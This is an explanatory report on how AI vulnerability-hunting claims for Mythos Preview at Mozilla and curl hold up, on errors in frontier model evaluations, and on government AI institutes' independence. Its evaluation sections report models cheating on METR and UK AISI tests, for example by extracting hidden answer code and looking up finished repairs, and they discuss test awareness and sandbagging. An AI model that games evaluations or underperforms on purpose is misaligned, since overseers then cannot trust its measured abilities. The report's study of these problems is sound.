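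The records of failed attempts also showed that a defence had stopped the model, which a count of flaws found would not show. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla had frozen those templates. The model tried this route many times and failed.

### Why 22 and 271 are not two scores on one test

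Anthropic's first search and Mozilla's later one differed in more than the model, so the ratio of 271 to 22 does not show that Mythos Preview was about twelve times as good as Opus 4.6. After fixing the first batch of flaws from Anthropic, Mozilla built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. It attributes the improvement mainly to more capable models and much better techniques for directing them, but does not say how much each contributed.

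Mozilla had also run Opus 4.6 in its own harness and found many previously unknown vulnerabilities, including complex ones. It reports that switching to a newer model improved the search, the test cases and the explanations. It did not publish how many flaws each model found in the same files with the same budget.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total consists of the 271 from Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that staff found in other ways or fixed in other releases. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, so the model accounts for roughly 300 of the 423. A jump that large is hard to explain without a better model, but Mozilla was also expanding its search at the time.

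SecurityWeek quoted Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying he had seen no bug "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". The model could still be a large advance, since few such researchers exist and none could examine so many files in a few weeks.

### curl: five reports and one flaw

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. The access was delayed, so someone who already had it ran the search for him. On 6 May he received a report covering 178,000 lines of code and listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with very few errors.

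In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools he had used before. But he cautioned that he had seen results for only one codebase and that the model might be better elsewhere. He also said that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

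The count was low partly because other AI tools had searched curl before Mythos Preview did. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from OpenAI and the security firms AISLE and ZeroPath had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including probably a dozen or more CVEs. The method also differed from Mozilla's. According to the report's notes, copies of the model read files in parallel, then rechecked each suspected flaw by inspecting the source code. That may help explain why three of the five findings were false.

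But curl still had many flaws. Its next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time, according to AISLE (2026). One had been in the code for about 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview searched. AISLE found six of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each, according to AISLE figures reported in Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*.

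### Did Stenberg change his mind?

The later record is more mixed than Anthropic's announcement or Stenberg's first verdict suggested. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool also showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), the curl team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities within days.

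Three weeks later an Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, reported the most serious curl flaw in almost three years. She had used OSS Scanner, a free service that runs Mythos and other Claude models on open-source projects (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). Stenberg explained the flaw in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026). When curl uploads a file to a malicious server, the server can cut the transfer short so that curl keeps a reference to memory it has already released. The server can then send data that lands in that memory, and curl may run the data as a program.

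The curl team confirmed the report within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. It rated the flaw's severity high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). It did not rate the flaw critical because a successful attack needs an upload of roughly 135 kilobytes, a particular arrangement of memory and an attack program of only about 23 bytes. Stenberg thought an attempt would most likely just crash curl.

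The 22 pending vulnerabilities had become 24 by the release on 14 October. AISLE announced that 18 of the CVEs from its audit were published that day. Stenberg wrote in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that AISLE had found 35 in about a year, more than any other group or person in curl's history. AISLE reported by far the most flaws, but Anthropic reported the worst one in the same release.

After joining OSS Scanner, curl received its first batch of reports in November. The email listed 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team had accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

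| 2026 | Search of curl | Reported as vulnerabilities | Accepted by curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 low |
| August | Mythos, repeated | 0 | none |
| August | AISLE | 29 | at least 6, all low |
| September | Anthropic researcher with OSS Scanner | at least 1 | at least 1 high |
| November | OSS Scanner, first batch | 45 | 5 low |

Curl accepted 20% of the reported vulnerabilities in May, about 21% of AISLE's in August and 11% in November. These figures are not strictly comparable, because curl had meanwhile raised its standard for what counts as even a low-severity vulnerability. But 41 of the 45 November reports identified something worth correcting. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality, but that the system behind them described bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

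He never withdrew his remark about marketing in these posts. His general opinion of AI tools did not need to change much, since he had already praised them in May. Tong's discovery weakens his statement that Anthropic's setup found nothing more advanced than other tools did. But it does little to support the April claims about Mythos Preview, because it came five months later from a researcher using a service whose exact models Anthropic doesn't disclose.

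### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

AISLE also tested whether Anthropic's best-known discoveries required a model like Mythos Preview. In April, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or inexpensive models the part of the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight detected the flaw, including one that costs about $0.11 per million tokens. On the older and subtler OpenBSD flaw, one small model reconstructed the whole problem, but another called the code robust.

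Fort had already done much of the search, though, by choosing the right function out of millions of lines of code, and he also told the models where the function's data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection, and Fort himself wrote that the test did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the function after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the faulty version and three times on the repaired one. The models found the flaw in every run on the faulty version, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version, and only one model was right every time.

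False alarms matter because flawed functions are rare. Let *b* be the share of functions that contain a serious flaw, *s* the share of flawed functions that a model flags, and *f* the share of sound functions that it flags. The share of its reports that are correct is then *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed, and the model flags every flawed function but also 10% of the sound ones. For every 1,000 functions, it produces one correct report and about 100 false ones, so about 1% of its reports are correct.

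Fort answered the objection with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program gave a cheap model every file in turn, and the model summarised the file, looked for flaws, and then challenged its own findings over several rounds. When given the entire 1,653-line file instead of the faulty function, six models caught the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. Most of the earlier false alarms disappeared, which supports AISLE's argument that the system around a model matters a great deal.

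He then used the program to search the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. It flagged hundreds of possible bugs, and he and his colleagues examined the top 30 or 40 with help from coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Model usage for the whole project cost less than $100, not counting the time experts spent reviewing the results.

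Fort also tried the program on 15 flaws that AISLE had found earlier in the encryption library OpenSSL. It reliably caught only a handful, and some of the others were not detected by any model. The small models also fell short on exploitation. The FreeBSD flaw left room for only about 304 bytes, but the attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed that. Several suggested other solutions, which Fort did not test.

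Security firms with early access gave more favourable accounts. According to SecurityWeek, Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, said Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. In penetration testing, specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. The claim is hard to check because it depends on how much a year of such testing normally finds.

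### What a count leaves out

The number of confirmed flaws from a search depends on at least four things: the number of flaws in the software (*F*), the share of the code that the search covers (*c*), the share of flaws in that code that the model detects (*d*), and the share of those that get through human review (*k*). The expected count is *F* × *c* × *d* × *k*, and only *d* is mainly a property of the model.

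Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and reviewers accept every genuine one. An excellent model that recognises 40% of flaws but searches only a quarter of the code will find 100, as will a mediocre model that recognises 10% and searches all of it. AISLE's case for cheap models rests on this trade-off between skill and coverage. It also explains why finding 271 flaws in Firefox is consistent with finding one in curl, since Firefox is far larger and other AI tools had already removed many of curl's easier flaws.

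The order of searches has a similar effect. AISLE presented its August result as six to zero against Anthropic and OpenAI. But curl had already repaired the flaws the other tools had found, so AISLE was searching for ones they had missed. A fair comparison would give each tool the same unrepaired version and count how many flaws they found in common.

That overlap would also help estimate how many flaws remain. If two independent searches find 30 and 20 flaws, with six in common, the second search caught 20% of what the first one found. If it caught the same share of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. Tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. When maintainers repair everything between searches, as at curl, there is no overlap to measure.

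Headline figures rarely include human labour, so it is easy to overlook. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, as he wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Each report took hours to days of work, according to slides from his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The curl team stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover. From 26 October it asked reporters to submit low and medium flaws in public so that more people could help, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws, but it also lets outsiders examine the team's verdicts.

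Severity ratings do not make flaws in different projects comparable. Mozilla rates a memory error high on the assumption that someone could exploit it. The curl team considered how unlikely a real attack was before giving the same rating to a flaw that Anthropic had already shown could run an attacker's code. The 180 high-rated Firefox flaws and the single high-rated curl flaw are therefore not on the same scale.

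Mozilla could run a better experiment, since it can easily swap models in its harness. It could give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same version of Firefox, the same files and the same budget, hide from its engineers which model wrote each report, and publish the rejected reports along with the accepted ones. The result would apply only to one browser and one harness, but it would measure the difference between the models far better than the counts of 22 and 271 do.

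### Who gains from the numbers

Mozilla received early access to the model and can now advertise a more secure browser, so it has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. But announcing 271 flaws in its own product may not be good publicity, and anyone can inspect the repairs in its public code.

Stenberg has competing interests. He earns his living from curl and says he takes criticism of it personally, so he might welcome a scan that finds little. Yet by mid-November his project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. He has also benefited from Anthropic's free scans and from AISLE, whose employees have contributed dozens of changes to curl.

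AISLE sells a system that can use models from any developer, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Its article about the August result ends with an offer to scan the reader's code. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the attacks it predicts. Anthropic gains customers, as well as goodwill from helping to repair widely used software.

None of this casts doubt on the individual flaws. curl's maintainers judged AISLE's and Anthropic's reports by the same procedure, and neither company had a say in the outcome. The companies have much more freedom to choose what to count. AISLE once compared its FreeBSD security advisories with those credited to Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini using Claude. In April 2026 alone, AISLE had three and Anthropic had two, but AISLE chose to include Anthropic's most famous FreeBSD discovery, which FreeBSD had published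 on 26 March, making the count three each.

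## Why can an honest, careful evaluator still be wrong?

Most parties to the dispute over curl had something to sell or defend. An evaluator with no such stake can still publish a wrong figure, because independence removes a motive for error but doesn't improve the test. Errors can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is, so an evaluator can't correct for all of them by being cautious.

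### One model, three time horizons

METR measures software ability by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. UK AISI uses a similar measure for hacking, but with an 80% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

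| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

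After its own test failed, METR still had to assess the risk, which meant relying more on OpenAI's figures. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, disclosed that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

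### How evaluators detect cheating

UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the full record of each run in its hacking tests. All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). These rates are minimums, because the language model checking the records can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and UK AISI thinks this is because training methods differ.

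Many attempts to cheat fail. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test logs and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. Of 498 tasks from that benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the automatic tests without properly fixing the bug, and o3 passed two by looking up a later version of the software. Five tasks out of 498 change a score by about one percentage point. Cheating distorted METR's result far more because METR had so few long tasks.

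Asking a model about its own cheating is not a reliable check. When UK AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. The institute's staff therefore read the records by hand before publishing capability results. They know of no cheating that has inflated those results, but they can't count any cases they missed.

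CAISI notes that reading the records also reveals broken tests. In one UK AISI exercise, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying until its attempts to reach the institute's own test systems set off a security alert. If nobody had noticed the error, the model's failure would have looked like a lack of ability.

### Answers the model has already seen

A model's score will be too high if the test's questions or answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination, or if the model finds them during the test. These two problems require different checks. Writing new questions after the model's release prevents contamination, but a model with internet access could still look up the answers.

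An evaluator can measure the effect of looking things up by blocking access and repeating the test. When the testing company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

An evaluator can alter test questions slightly to check whether a model saw the originals in training. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an article on private evaluators, cites research in which models did significantly worse on altered versions of GSM-8K, a set of mathematics problems, despite good scores on the original. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. It also recommends private tasks, although outsiders can't inspect those for mistakes.

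### Too small a budget

Weak elicitation can lead an evaluator to underestimate a model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon on its hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a low limit can also hide how quickly models are improving.

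The effect of inference compute depends heavily on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger compute budgets than published evaluations normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
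| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair and features) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

An evaluator can tell that a budget was too small if the score was still rising at the limit. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues calculate [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2, where *y*(*B*) is the score with a budget of *B* tokens. This gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in budget, and they treat the score as levelling off if the gain is below 1. Suppose a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million. The gain is about 10, so the score was still rising and 63% is only a lower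 bound on what the model can do.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a better harness (the software around the model) might produce further gains. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work during a long run.

### Why companies' SWE-bench scores are hard to compare

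An evaluator can underestimate a model by limiting how many tokens it can use. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, barely improve beyond 16 million tokens, but many evaluators stop far sooner. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published budgets range from 473,000 to 16 million tokens. UK AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro.

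A model's score also depends on how many answers it may submit. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points over the first submission. The gain was 16.0 points when models were told after each submission whether it was right, and 12.7 points when they were not. Two companies could honestly report scores more than 14 points apart for the same model if one allowed a single submission and the other several.

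Evaluators also choose whether to give models internet access. CAISI left it on for SWE-bench Verified so that models could install the software they needed, and o3 used it to look up finished repairs. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could also fail because of the operating system or the version of the programming language. A company that reports only "SWE-bench" and a percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare results.

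### When tests become too easy

According to OpenAI, frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As scores approach the maximum, a larger share of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the test. Three experts reviewed each problem when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI still found faults when it later audited 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve. If a test rejects correct repairs, even a perfect model can't score 100%, and a better model may show no improvement. Evaluators have to audit the failures to tell whether the model or the test is at fault.

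METR ran into a similar limit. According to its February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

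Even with enough long tasks, the horizon depends on how accurately METR knows how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly what they can do.

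Equal proportional increases in task length also do not mean equal increases in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

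Open-ended tasks still require human judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. That is informative, but graders have their own preferences. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes a simulation of two companies that each sell training data and also evaluate models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the companies' experts. Each wrote answers to train one model, then judged both models on 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time.

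Both judges saw the same answers, so the gap of nearly 12 points came from the judges, not the models. The effect might be larger or smaller with human experts. Hiding the models' names would probably not remove it, since a judge can still favour a familiar style.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may score higher or lower than it otherwise would. It might do worse on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, if a high score could delay its release. It might also behave more carefully than usual because it expects scrutiny.

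The safety lab Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But according to OpenAI's guidance, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, and in none from the comparison version. The good scores are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

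A model's suspicions about a test may also be mistaken. Forkast reported that in one Apollo test, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the evaluator was measuring in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work this out. An evaluator can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a suspicious model will always do better or worse.

Paired tests offer a better check. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the average effects were small, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer did. Comparing behaviour can expose the effect even when the reasoning doesn't, but only for differences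 the evaluator thinks to test.

### The wrong version and too little time

An evaluator may also accurately test a different version of the model from the one people use. The score can then be too low for the model in use, as with Mythos Preview in April, or too high, as with o3. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final checkpoint. An evaluator without the final checkpoint has to record exactly which version it tested and repeat key tests after release.

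Time pressure makes several of these errors more likely. UK AISI warns that faster releases could leave outsiders unable to check their results properly, though it doesn't estimate how large the resulting errors would be. An evaluator without enough time to improve its harness will tend to report a score that is too low, and one without enough time to read transcripts may report a score that is too high. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 would have been about twice as high if nobody had reviewed the runs.

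### Should the developer help?

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators advises them to start with the claim they want to test. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of a realistic attacker. Their reports should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging.

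The guidance also recommends considering the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $50 an attempt costs $1,000 per success on average, which a serious attacker might easily afford.

This is mostly good advice, and UK AISI's research supports much of it. But OpenAI also gives evaluators specific instructions for getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own software for coding agents. METR received a Codex setup guide for its test of Sol.

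Evaluators have good reason to want this help. Many of METR's checks on the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR had not missed any useful technique. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that METR's usual harness was almost certainly worse than Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A reply, apparently from METR's staff, said METR had tested both products but conceded that it had too few long tasks.

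Whether a developer's help improves a test depends on the result. If a model completes a hard task without cheating, it has the ability, whoever wrote the harness. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the developer may not have shared its best methods, and developers sometimes have reason to prefer a low score.

The choice of harness can also bias comparisons between models. OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible shared harness for coding agents because its code is open. But OpenAI builds Codex for its own models, so using it may favour them. Evaluators can check for this by running every model in several harnesses, which the guidance also allows.

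An evaluator can also run the developer's setup alongside its own and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra. If the developer's setup scores higher, the evaluator's was missing something, and if it scores lower, the developer's advice was not the best available.

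## Are government institutes independent of the companies they test?

Government institutes sell no models and don't depend on developers' fees, so they avoid the most obvious conflicts of interest. But most can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to supply it. They also answer to governments that buy AI, seek investment from AI companies and compete with other countries over the technology. An institute may therefore face pressure from politicians even if it faces none from companies.

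The main bodies are UK AISI, CAISI in the United States, and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law.

### What the three bodies can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, according to its website. The government created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and it has more than 100 technical staff. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but stresses that it is not a regulator. Developers do not have to give it new models before release or tell it about incidents. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company can still release it. The committee counted the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt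 their deployment among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

CAISI belongs to NIST, part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It too relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so UK AISI's is about $80 million. Britain announced a further £120 million for UK AISI in October.

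The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer, under threat of the same fine, to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

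| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science and technology department | Commerce Department, through NIST | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | AI Act |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can act afterwards |

Even in the EU, a developer can release a model without the Office's approval. The Office's powers also cover only models on the European market, so they probably would not cover one that a company supplied only to American organisations.

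A regulator with legal power over developers may still lack the ability to test their models. The Commission planned for about 140 staff at the Office, but these include lawyers, economists and policy specialists. In 2025 it put about €9 million of technical evaluation work out to tender. The Office's best-known publications so far are guidelines and a code of practice that tell companies how to comply with the law. UK AISI has no power to demand a model, but it has published far more about what models can do.

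### What public money and secrecy make possible

Because it is publicly funded, UK AISI could spend five months building a simulated company network without first finding a customer for the results. A commercial evaluator would have had to charge someone for that work, most likely the developers. Public funding also lets an institute test models whose developers don't want to pay for an assessment.

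Governments also know things that private evaluators do not. The AI Security Institute has argued that state bodies can use national security expertise in their tests, and that working out how a model might contribute to an attack often requires sensitive information about attackers and their methods. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, for instance, an evaluator needs to know which steps real attackers find hardest. But when a test is secret, outsiders have to trust the institute much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

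A public institute can also run the same tests for years. UK AISI compared the hacking abilities of leading open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which only their developers control. Through most of 2025, the open models performed about as well as closed ones released 6 to 10 months earlier. The institute, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from China, reports that the gap has since narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. It could measure this change only because it had also tested earlier closed models. If a developer withholds several models, the record will have gaps that are hard to fill later.

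The institute has described itself both as an independent check on companies' claims and as a "constructive partner" to them. These roles are compatible most of the time. When testers find a way around a model's safeguards before release, the developer usually wants to know, and UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The roles conflict when the developer would rather not see a result published, because an institute without legal powers has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it publishes.

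### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 UK AISI lost early access to American models because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US policy on computer security. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to offer the model to more US and foreign partners.

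Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI did not get to test these models in advance either, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October report in the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. By mid-November UK AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

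A senior official gave two reasons for the request. The first was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious argument, because a leaked model that can break into well-defended networks could do a lot of harm. The second was "Because they're American companies", which suggests that the US government also sees early access as a national privilege that it can grant or withhold.

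Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that UK AISI can no longer assume it will have privileged access. A short delay can matter when developers release models every few weeks. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on, and it is too late to warn the developer before release.

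A British law on access would only partly solve this problem. If a company refused to cooperate for its own reasons, the law would let the government make testing a condition of doing business in Britain. But as the Commons committee acknowledged, the developers of most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the US government forbade a company to share a model abroad, the company would probably obey and delay its British launch. Stan noted that earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

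### Britain's other dealings with developers

The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country and help improve public services, as well as provide models for testing. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. An agreement with OpenAI followed in July, covering possible investment in British infrastructure, government use of the company's models, and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. UK AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These agreements give the institute regular contact with researchers who know the models well. But they are voluntary, and two of them link safety work to commercial relationships that ministers want to succeed.

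The October 2026 budget announcement made this mixture of aims plainer. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included UK AISI's extra £120 million in a package that also promotes British AI companies, chip design and the use of AI across the economy. The package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies' contribution could therefore be twice the government's at face value, though credits usually cost a company less than that because they give access to a product it already has.

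The credits are for the lab, not UK AISI, and there is no sign that they have affected any test. But they give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two companies that UK AISI examines. If the institute found a serious problem in a model the new lab relied on, its scientists might report it as they would any other, but their minister would find it harder to decide what to do next.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want UK AISI to play a part in industrial policy, by helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and helping government departments set requirements for the testing they buy. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. More good testing firms would be useful, but an institute expected to make the industry grow may find it awkward to say that the industry's work is poor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this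 role would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

Staff also move between institutes and developers. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Few people know how to test these models, and many of them learned at developers, so an institute that refused to hire from developers would be less competent. Moves from institutes to developers are more worrying, since someone who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

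UK AISI is also close to the prime minister. In September 2026, Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This probably helps test results reach decision-makers, but it also means that a senior figure at the institute advises on policy that the institute's findings may support or undermine.

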